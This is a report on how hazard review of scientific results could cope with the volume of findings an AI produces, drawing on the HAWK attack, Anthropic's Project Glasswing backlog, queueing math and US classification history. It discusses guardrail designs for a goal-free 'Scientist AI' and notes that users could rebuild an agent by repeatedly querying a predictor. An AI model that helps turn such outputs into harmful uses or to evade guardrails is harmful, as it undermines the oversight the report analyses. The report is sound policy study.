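# Reviewing for hazards at the volume of findings a scientific AI could produce

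## What is a hazard review, and why would a scientific AI strain it?

A hazard review is a check on whether publishing a scientific result could help someone cause serious harm, done before the result becomes public. Normally, a person with the right training reads one result at a time and decides what should happen to it. A scientific AI, meaning an AI system that produces predictions, explanations, designs or proofs, could produce results much faster than reviewers can read them. In this report, a finding is any result that comes up for a decision on release.

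On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published one such finding, an attack on a digital signature scheme named HAWK. Digital signatures let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today if anyone builds a powerful enough one. After two years of expert scrutiny, HAWK had reached the third round of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) search for new standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that developing the attack took about 60 hours of work and $100,000 in usage fees. One researcher developed it with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, mostly leaving the model to run and advising it on project management. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the regular high-dimensional grids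 of points on which HAWK's security rests.

The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but had left open whether one could be found. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed that it could. To recover a secret key for HAWK with size parameter n, an attacker need only find the shortest vector in a lattice of about n/2 dimensions. The difficulty of this standard problem grows exponentially with the dimension, so HAWK keys have about half the strength their designers intended. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers offered as a challenge, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger keys remains impractical.

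No production system used HAWK, so nobody stood to be harmed that day. The weakness could have harmed future users who relied on HAWK signatures if NIST had adopted the scheme and somebody had found the weakness afterwards. The cryptographer Matthew Green judged in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK "had a real chance at standardization". Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June, asked academics whether its results were valid, and sent advance copies to partners in government and industry. It then published the paper with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on July 29.

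### The steps of a review

Reviewers need to know what a finding claims and whether it is true before they can judge how dangerous it is. This was fairly easy for the HAWK attack, because anyone can run the code and watch it recover a key. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can run this attack, because it would require 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted on request. Claude Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

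The reviewer also has to decide how much to count as one finding. The HAWK attack could be one item or three (the symmetry, the proof and the working code), each with its own decision. The unit can even be a whole project. According to the US National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal policy now includes independent assessments of some life sciences projects. Such a review can start before the project has produced a result.

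The reviewer next asks what harm the finding enables, and for whom. Biosecurity has a written test for this from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The NSABB defined dual-use research of concern as research that one can reasonably anticipate will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. The word "directly" narrows the test a good deal, because almost any biology could contribute to harm after enough further work. A reviewer has to know how that work is done to judge how much of it a finding would need.

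A finding that repeats what is already public adds little danger, so the reviewer asks what outsiders know or are about to learn. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack, thought only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. If that person worked independently, keeping the finding secret would have protected it for only a few days. A literature search would have found the earlier attacks, but recognizing how close they had come took someone like van Gent.

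Then the reviewer weighs the benefit of release, which is awkward because the same text often helps both defenders and attackers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests, where the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender. They proved that if the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every such game, it also lets the attacker work out his.

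Partial release can do better. In another of their games, four situations are equally likely, and neither player knows which one holds. Public knowledge of the situation helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. The defender wins half of her games if the situation is always announced or never announced, but three quarters if it is announced only when the news favors her. This gain illustrates the argument for hazard review, although it assumes a reviewer who sorts the situations without error and at no cost.

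Outside such games, weighing risks against benefits is a matter of judgment, and a common starting point is to presume release. Testimony from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (2016) on dual-use research recommended limiting communication only where the risks "clearly outweigh" the potential benefits.

The reviewer can then choose among five outcomes, and may combine them.

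- Publish: release the finding in full.
- Edit: release it without the parts that would help an attacker most. Domestic Preparedness recounts how in 2011 the NSABB recommended this for a paper by Ron Fouchier and colleagues on the spread of H5N1 bird flu between mammals.
- Delay: hold the finding until those at risk have had time to respond.
- Restrict: give it only to vetted recipients.
- Withhold: release it to nobody.

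Anthropic restricted access to the HAWK attack in June, delayed publication for some weeks and then published it in full. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to restricted advice, since the advice is no longer public, but only as long as vetting keeps attackers out. Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker may find it worthwhile to imitate a defender for a long time if the eventual advice is valuable enough. Withholding advice can also help an attacker, because silence can be informative. In one of their examples, the attacker knows that the AI would announce that the defender was strong, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender ends up worse off on average than if the AI had not existed.

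Finally, the reviewer records the reason and allows an appeal. The NSABB developed its tools for communication decisions partly to make those decisions consistent, and reviewers can hardly be consistent with earlier decisions that nobody explained. A written reason also helps later reviewers tell when a decision no longer applies. For example, an attack on a signature scheme stops being hazardous once everyone has abandoned the scheme, and if the reviewer noted this, someone else can later release the paper without repeating the analysis. An appeal gives the researcher a second opinion, preferably from someone who did not make the original decision.

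Software can search the literature, record the reasons for decisions, and route appeals. Experts are needed to establish the claim, trace the harm, judge how close other people are to the same finding, and weigh the benefit. An appeal requires the same expertise again. A narrow subfield may have only a few dozen people with that expertise, and they have their own research to do.

HAWK was a relatively easy case because the code ran, known designers could confirm the result, and nobody yet depended on the scheme. Even so, Anthropic was soon short of people. It had widened its search, and the same model had produced attacks on reduced versions of two more ciphers, LEA and Serpent-128, along with smaller gains against several other algorithms. Anthropic wrote that it was reaching the limits of its own knowledge and that verification had taken up most of its time for months. *AI Scientists as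 Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at journals, where AI-generated manuscripts arrive faster than the review system can evaluate them. All of that effort goes into checking whether results are correct and worth having. A hazard review would require another reading from the same specialists, and a backlog would grow whenever findings arrived faster than those specialists could review them.

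### An AI that explains but does not act

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, called Scientist AI. A world model generates theories that explain the available observations and weights each one by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. An inference machine then returns the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right, averaged over the weighted theories. If someone asked whether a certain change to a virus would make it spread more easily, the system would return a probability, whatever that person meant to do with it.

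The proposal responds to the fear that people could lose control of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the ability to act to computing probabilities, and uses training meant to keep goals from forming. The system keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

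The answers can still be harmful, because the danger in a finding depends on what it contains and who reads it, not on its producer's motives. The 2025 proposal lists the design of bioweapons, better explosives and tailored political propaganda among the possible misuses. Accuracy increases the danger, since a reliable answer is more useful to a would-be attacker than a doubtful one. A user could also recreate an agent by repeatedly asking the AI what somebody pursuing a given goal would do next and then doing it.

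Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail as the remedy. A second instance of the system estimates the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set limit. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law, regulation and international agreements.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), leaves the release decision to a separate deployment layer, which can answer, withhold the answer or check it against the guardrail. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. The main theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, but only for harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The paper explicitly excludes misuse by people who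 put an honest predictor to harmful ends. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hazardous findings, because they involve no error and one correct answer may be enough to cause harm.

So the custodian, meaning whoever runs the system, still decides on release. The custodian can hand the daily work to the guardrail, but someone still has to set the limit and check whether the estimates of harm are reliable. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the system's data would contain enough information for it to recognize the relevant hazards. The number of decisions could also be very large, because a system that answers questions produces something like a finding each time it is asked one.

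### Two errors and four measures

A human or automated reviewer can make two kinds of error. Over-withholding means keeping back a finding that could safely have been released, as would have happened if Anthropic had withheld the HAWK attack and NIST had then standardized a weak scheme. Under-withholding means releasing a finding that should have been kept back, such as a practical attack on a signature scheme that banks still use. Appeals mostly catch over-withholding, because a researcher whose paper is withheld will complain. Few people have a reason to appeal a release, which by then can't be undone.

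Four terms describe how often these errors occur. In the table, a classifier is software that sorts items into categories, here hazardous and harmless. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all findings that are in fact hazardous | If 1 finding in 1,000 is hazardous, the base rate is 0.1%. |
| Sensitivity | The share of hazardous findings that a reviewer or classifier flags | A reviewer who flags 9 of 10 hazardous findings has a sensitivity of 90%. |
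| False-positive rate | The share of harmless findings that a reviewer or classifier wrongly flags | A classifier that flags 5 of every 100 harmless findings has a false-positive rate of 5%. |
| Threshold | The score above which an automated reviewer flags a finding | With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags a finding that scores 0.85 and passes one that scores 0.75. |

The base rate depends on the findings, and reviewers cannot change it. Testimony from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland included the phrase "very rare instances", which suggests that the base rate is low, at least for research by people. The custodian chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more hazardous findings but also stops more harmless ones, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate tend to rise together.

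Reviewers with the same overall accuracy can tend to make different errors. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes whole machine-learning papers and an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference would accept a paper. They tested the reviewer on human-written papers from 2025 and compared its results with those of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% for both. But the software wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that deserved rejection and missed 17% of the good ones, while the humans wrongly accepted 17% and missed 52%. The test measured quality rather than hazard, but if the reviewers had been flagging hazardous findings with the same error rates, the software would have held up about half of the harmless ones and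 the humans would have let through about half of the hazardous ones.

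## What happens when findings arrive faster than reviewers can read them?

How fast a backlog grows depends first on how many findings a scientific AI produces, and that number varies a good deal with what a reviewer counts as a finding.

### How many findings could there be?

In 2023 *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported 2.2 million new crystal structures. The structures came from GNoME, a system that proposes arrangements of atoms and predicts which would be stable. The researchers judged about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found few entries that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were close variants of known compounds, and some contained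 radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

Suppose a specialist takes four hours to review each structure and a team reviews 200 a week. Reviewing all 2.2 million would take about 210 years, and the stable ones alone would take nearly 37. The dispute over the predictions' quality hardly changes these estimates, because someone has to look at a prediction to learn whether it is trivial.

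The same work was also one dataset and one paper, so a reviewer could have dealt with it in a single decision. But nobody can read 380,000 entries quickly, so a reviewer who approves the whole dataset is approving the method or a sample, and could miss a hazardous entry. A whole model is a larger unit still, because releasing it also releases whatever people later get it to predict. The reviewer has to decide about findings that don't exist yet. Reviewing small pieces of work carries a different risk. A reviewer who saw only the hidden symmetry from the HAWK attack might have approved it without realizing that a proof and working code would follow.

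Laboratory work limits the number of findings in some fields. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to approach zero while physical tests stay expensive. They point to drug development, where the inflation-adjusted cost of an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. If reviewers saw only tested results, they might get a manageable number from chemistry and medicine. This limit doesn't apply to mathematics and software, where a computer can do much of the testing. A prediction can also be hazardous before anyone tests it. For example, a list of likely toxins would save a poisoner work even if half the entries were wrong.

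Jimenez and colleagues suggest that perhaps the overwhelming majority of scientific papers extend or recombine existing knowledge, and that AI is very good at this. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Even a century of progress in ten years would be ten times the normal pace. If findings grew at the same rate, a field whose reviewers now handle 100 a week would receive 1,000. Slow experiments could hold progress well below that forecast. Findings could still multiply faster than progress, because many may lead nowhere, and reviewers would still have to make a decision about each one.

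### Project Glasswing

Software security is the closest real case. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, so a report of one can be hazardous until somebody fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

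Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first open-source results. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, had assessed 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

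To assess each finding, a reviewer reproduces the flaw, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic identified this human work, along with designing and deploying patches, as the bottleneck. The table below covers flaws of every severity from May to November. The May figures come mostly from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, and the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produced, before anyone checked it.

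| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the list grew by about 640 candidates a week, while the firms reviewed about 190. The number that no outside firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At 190 a week, the firms would need more than three years to review these candidates, even if the models found nothing more. The comparison is rough because the November totals include flaws that other Claude models found.

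A flaw can wait for someone to check it, for Anthropic to report it, or for maintainers to patch it. In May, most of the waiting flaws that the model had rated high or critical were waiting for a check. About 4,450 had not been checked, 827 had passed the check but not been reported, and about 455 had been reported but not patched. By November, roughly 28,000 candidates of all severities had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer, while about 4,500 reported flaws still lacked a patch.

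Repair was slow too. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably excludes unpatched flaws. It said the number of patches was low partly because the usual 90-day repair period had only begun. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches in the November count were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of the May reports would still have had no known patch after five months, apart from any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates.

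Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a different model. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to these users owning the code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordination between organizations.

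The custodian of a scientific AI would face a delay while each finding is checked, and a further delay for repairs only if someone can fix what the finding threatens. A report of a software flaw is safe to publish once maintainers have patched the program and users have installed the patch. The human body can't be quickly modified to resist a new toxin, so a recipe for one could stay hazardous indefinitely.

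#### Doubts about the data

The security expert Bruce Schneier didn't trust the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he noted that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand." His main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to take its word. Anthropic's reason was that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders can't check the claim without them.

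As a partial remedy, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash and has not changed it since. While the details remain secret, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether a flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's complaint still applies to most of the list.

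By November, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of reviewed flaws, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the rate covers only about 17% of the candidates. The firms gave priority to flaws rated high or critical, so the rate may not hold for the remaining candidates.

Some criticism overstates how slowly flaws are being fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, Patrick Garrity counted only 15 more fixes between September and November, while the list of findings grew by 11,813. He was counting entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. KIberblick explains that those 217 entries are only part of the 629 flaws that maintainers had patched. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting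 to Trickle In* (2026) put that larger count at 421 in September, so it rose by 208, which is slow but far from a standstill.

#### Passing the queue to someone else

In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends its model's vulnerability reports straight to open-source maintainers who sign up for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't check these reports first, so the maintainers have to do it themselves. Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

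The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic rated 44 of them low and one medium. By November 14 the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. This is compatible with the testers' result, since they had looked only at findings rated high or critical, but maintainers have to read the weak reports too.

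Curl also shows how quickly a small team can fall behind. In 2025 it had seven reviewers and received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report usually occupied several reviewers and took from hours to days, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one stretch in October 2026, about ten reports a day arrived, roughly 20 times the earlier rate. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, fixing and dismissing them, according to his *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In early December, OSS Scanner sent 25 more findings, all rated low. The team put them off until after its next release, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

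### A queue of 1,000 findings a week

Suppose a scientific AI produces 1,000 findings a week, and each takes four hours to review. If the custodian employs 20 reviewers who work 40 hours a week, each can review ten findings a week. Together they clear 200, so the backlog grows by 800 findings a week.

After a year the backlog is 52 × 800 = 41,600 findings. If reviewers read 200 a week in order of arrival, the last finding to arrive that year waits 208 weeks, or four years. Each further week of arrivals adds four weeks to the wait. After five years the backlog is 208,000 and a new arrival waits 20 years.

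These figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers take no holidays and hear no appeals, and that only one person reads each finding. If two people had to read each one, the team would clear 100 a week, and a finding that arrived at the end of the first year would wait nine years. To keep up with one reader per finding, the custodian would need 100 reviewers instead of 20. If it hired nobody until the end of the first year and then tried to clear the backlog within another year, it would need 180 reviewers, which may be far more than a narrow subfield has.

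Once a team keeps up, a simple rule connects the backlog with the wait. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, is

L = λW

where L is the average number of findings in the system, λ is the average number that arrive per week and W is the average number of weeks each spends there. If 1,000 findings arrive a week and each takes three weeks from arrival to decision, then 3,000 are in the system at a typical moment. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in and however much the reading times vary. It follows that a custodian who can't reduce arrivals can shorten the average wait only by having fewer findings in hand at once. The law needs a stable system, however. With 800 findings added to the backlog every week, the averages never settle, and the only useful calculation is the backlog divided by the number cleared per week.

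Reviewers who can handle 1,010 findings a week can still fall behind when an average of 1,000 arrive, because findings don't arrive evenly. In a quiet week some reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the spare hours for a busy one.

How much this matters depends on how findings arrive and who can read them. The table gives the average time from arrival to decision in three versions of the example, calculated with standard queueing formulas. In the first, findings arrive one at a time at random, and any reviewer can read any finding. In the second, the findings and the review capacity are split evenly among 100 specialties, each with its own queue. In the third, any reviewer can read any finding, but the AI delivers findings in batches of 1,000 at random times, averaging one batch a week.

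| Weekly capacity for 1,000 arrivals | One at a time, shared reviewers | One at a time, 100 specialties | Batches of 1,000, shared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | Less than a day | 10 weeks | 50 weeks |
| 1,100 | Less than a day | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 1,500 | Less than a day | 1 day | 1 week |

The long wait in the batch column is easy to reproduce by hand. If two batches land in the same week, a team that can read 1,010 findings a week ends it 990 behind. The team can normally reduce that backlog by only ten a week, so it needs about 99 weeks to catch up, and another double week will probably come before then.

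The first of the three versions is the least realistic. A cryptographer can't judge a virology result, so the queues would be at least partly separate. AI findings also tend to come in bunches, as curl's 45 reports did, because a system delivers everything at once when it completes a run. A scientific AI would probably have both problems, and its custodian would need a good deal more capacity than it takes to review the average number of findings.

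### How delay turns into withholding

In the first example, a finding stays secret for four years because the custodian releases nothing unread and the reviewers don't get to it, though nobody decides to keep it secret that long. The effect on the researcher is much like a refusal, except that there is no written reason to dispute and no decision to appeal. Government archives have built up similar backlogs of secret records.

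Most findings in such a backlog would be harmless. If 1 finding in 1,000 were hazardous, the 41,600 findings waiting after a year would include about 42 hazardous ones, and the custodian could safely have released the rest. Some of the harmless findings would lose their value while they waited. In Glasswing, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

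Waiting can be dangerous as well as wasteful, because an attacker may independently discover a real flaw while it sits in a queue and the people who could repair it don't know it exists. According to the Anthropic dashboard, many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity. For these flaws, the hazard review has in effect ended with a decision to tell the maintainers, but the delay still keeps the information from them.

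A custodian could avoid indefinite delay by releasing any finding that nobody had read by a deadline, but the same shortage of reviewers would then cause under-withholding. Reviewers in the example can read only 200 of each 1,000 findings, so the other 800 would be released unread. If 1 finding in 1,000 is hazardous and reviewers choose what to read at random, about 42 hazardous findings would be released each year.

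Curl chose a more careful version of early release. Since October 26 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the volume of reports. Over the last few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity. Most reports therefore no longer need secrecy, and outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can now read about minor flaws before a patch exists, but the maintainers accepted that risk because they were close to exhaustion.

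Reviewers can also read the most dangerous-looking findings first, as Anthropic's partner firms do. This puts scarce hours where they are likely to matter most if the initial ratings are good, but Claude's ratings tended to run high. Garrity reports that, among flaws both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Selection may explain part of that gap, because the flaws Claude rated highly were the most likely to reach a maintainer.

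Overrating a finding wastes reviewers' time, but underrating one is more dangerous when the queue is overloaded. If new arrivals fill the top 200 places every week, the 800 findings below them are never read. A hazardous finding that the model rated as minor would stay among them. It is hard to estimate from the firms' results how often that happens, because the firms concentrated on the flaws at the top. The custodian would have to leave the 800 unread in storage, release them based on the model's rating, or limit the AI's output to what its reviewers can read.

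## What does the record of US government secrecy show about review at volume?

Federal agencies in the United States decide millions of times a year whether a document should be secret, and decades later they have to decide whether to release it. Presidential orders have governed these decisions since 1940. Most of the documents concern diplomacy, intelligence and weapons rather than science, but the task is similar to reviewing an AI's findings because there are more items than reviewers can read and the standard leaves a lot to judgment.

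US officials classify information when they judge that disclosing it could damage national security. They label it Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees the secrecy system. Agencies reported 1,661 delegations of authority to classify in fiscal 2024, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

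People with security clearances then copy these rulings onto new documents, a step called derivative classification. An analyst who quotes a Secret cable in a memo marks the memo Secret. An engineer writing about a missile can check whether its range is secret in a classification guide, a written list of what to keep secret, at what level and for how long. One entry can therefore lead to thousands of secret documents, and nobody with original authority reads most of them.

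### The Moynihan commission

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) explains that its mandate was to recommend ways to reduce the volume of classified information and thereby better protect legitimate secrets. The commission also examined how the government grants security clearances. Its 12 members included senators from both parties and John Deutch, then director of central intelligence. In March 1997 they unanimously issued 16 recommendations.

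According to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's final report, agencies cut the number of original classifiers from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995. But 94% of classification actions between 1990 and 1995 were derivative, and an estimated three million government and industry employees could take them. These employees relied on older documents and on thousands of guides, many of them hundreds of pages long. Some guides contradicted each other, and some did not account for information that was already public.

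A custodian short of experts might well divide hazard review in the same way, with a few specialists writing rules and many other people applying them. This saves expert time, but reviewers will repeat mistakes in the rules. If a guide describes a hazard too broadly, everyone who follows it correctly will withhold too much.

Agencies reported about 3.5 million classification actions in 1995. The commission considered this an extremely rough estimate, because agencies extrapolated from samples taken at different times. The government also faced the problem of what to count as one item. One action could cover a single page or a document of several hundred pages, so the totals were a poor measure of how much information was secret.

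### How much was overclassified?

Overclassification means marking information secret when releasing it would not do enough damage to justify secrecy. Estimates of how common it was differed widely. The oversight office had for years put the share of documents classified unnecessarily at 1% to 10%. In 1992 it reported that, of nearly 11,000 documents reviewed, 1.5% should not have been classified and another 1.7% were questionable. The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 1995 that the department's classification process was fundamentally sound.

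At the other extreme, the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a system in 1985 under which roughly 90% of what was then classified would no longer qualify. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, also thought only 10% of classification legitimately protected secrets.

Part of this gap comes from the standard each group used. Inspectors at the oversight office asked whether documents met the existing rules, which were broad. The House staff asked how much would remain secret under narrower rules. A dull report on a foreign ministry could satisfy the inspectors and still be among the nine-tenths that would not stay secret under the narrower rules. The people making the estimates also had a stake in the result, since the low figures came from officials inside the system and the House figure came from staff who wanted to replace it.

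The Moynihan Commission concluded that agencies classified more than national security required, but it didn't settle on a figure for how much more. It thought that precise measurement might be futile and was unlikely to help anyone understand the causes. It gave examples from its own visits instead. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives because the person who signed it worked under cover. Leaving out the name would have made the memo unclassified. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word that had little to do with the topic. When commission staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

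In the first two cases, some information did need protecting, and the mistake was to withhold a whole document when a small edit would have been enough. A hazard reviewer with 200 findings to clear could easily make the same mistake, because withholding a paper takes less time than working out which paragraph is dangerous.

### Why classifiers kept too much

The rules encouraged secrecy. Classifiers were supposed to ask whether information fell into an eligible category and then whether disclosing it could cause damage. But from 1982 to 1995, the presidential order in force required that information meeting this test "shall be classified", and in practice classifiers often treated everything in an eligible category as secret. The 1995 order made classification optional and instructed officials to leave information unclassified if they significantly doubted the need for secrecy. Two years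 later, the commission found that people were still classifying by rote.

Classifiers did much the same with declassification dates. The 1982 order let them write "Originating Agency's Determination Required" on a document instead of a date. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, 95% of the documents classified in 1992 carried that marking. Applying it took no thought, but a reviewer would later have to examine every one of those documents.

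Unnecessary secrecy also had almost no consequences for the classifier. Other people had to store the document, guard it, investigate everyone who needed to see it and eventually review it for release. Most derivative classifiers did not put their names on their decisions, and few supervisors evaluated them on how well they classified, but a harmful disclosure could lead to an investigation. A few agencies, including the CIA and the Department of Energy, did require names and reported few administrative problems, so the anonymity was avoidable.

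The vast majority of derivative classifiers also received little or no training, and many did not realize that they were classifying anything. Those who handled releases often had backgrounds in security rather than in history or policy. At one Energy Department laboratory, many applicants for classification officer jobs were security guards seeking promotion. One employee described colleagues who saw members of the public requesting records as "the enemy" and felt that the agency did not pay them to provide access.

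Referral slowed review further. If a document contained information from another agency, the reviewer had to send that agency a copy and wait for its answer. Some copies had to go by government courier, and agencies had no deadline for replying. Up to a third of the State Department's declassification work consisted of referrals to or from other agencies, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that 90% of its product needed referral.

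Requiring several approvals can also keep more secret than any one reviewer would. Suppose a document needs approval from three agencies, and each would independently release 80% of what it sees. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, would be released. Real agencies' judgments are not independent, so the effect would normally be smaller. But a custodian who sends each finding to a virologist, a chemist and a security specialist, and releases it only if all three approve, should still expect to withhold more than any one of them would.

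### The queue of old records

In declassification review, officials examine secret records to decide whether they can be made public. Under President Clinton's 1995 order, records more than 25 years old would become public from 2000 unless an agency claimed an exemption. To prepare, agencies surveyed their holdings, many for the first time. From their answers, the Moynihan Commission estimated that more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still secret. Agencies planned to review about 719 million of these and exempt the rest from automatic release. A little over a year after the order took effect, they had declassified about 57 million. At that pace, the remaining 662 million would have taken more than a decade.

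The page counts were probably too high, because agencies had counted boxes that appeared to hold classified records, and some of those boxes were partly empty or held mostly unclassified papers and duplicates. Staff also found shoes, drug samples and a mock hand grenade. They still had to open each box to learn what was in it.

The order was meant to spare agencies from reading every line, but most planned to do so anyway. They had never released records in any other way, and their file labels were too vague to trust. Some agencies estimated the cost of this review at a dollar or more per page.

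In the decade or so after the order, agencies declassified more than a billion pages, almost four times as many as in the previous 15 years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). The deadline for automatic release still slipped to the end of 2006. The National Archives also had to process the pages before readers could see them, and about 450 million pages that agencies had already reviewed were waiting at its College Park building. The auditors wrote that delaying access can amount to denying it.

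The backlog remained despite all this work because more records turned 25 every year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond “A Declassification System That Does Not Work”*, an Archives official puts declassification spending from 1997 to 2007 at $1.343 billion, excluding the intelligence agencies, whose spending was secret. In 2009, the Archives still held 408 million classified pages that were at least 25 years old. Agencies held an estimated 1.24 billion more that they would have to review over the next 25 years.

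### Would two reviewers agree?

All of these reviews assume that careful reviewers would make roughly the same decisions about a document. Blanton and Harper (2023), of the National Security Archive, a private group that requests and publishes government records, gave a Senate committee a counterexample. The government had released one of Colin Powell's White House emails twice, ten days apart, with almost completely different passages blacked out. The same reviewer had made both sets of cuts and, in the rush, had forgotten the earlier ones.

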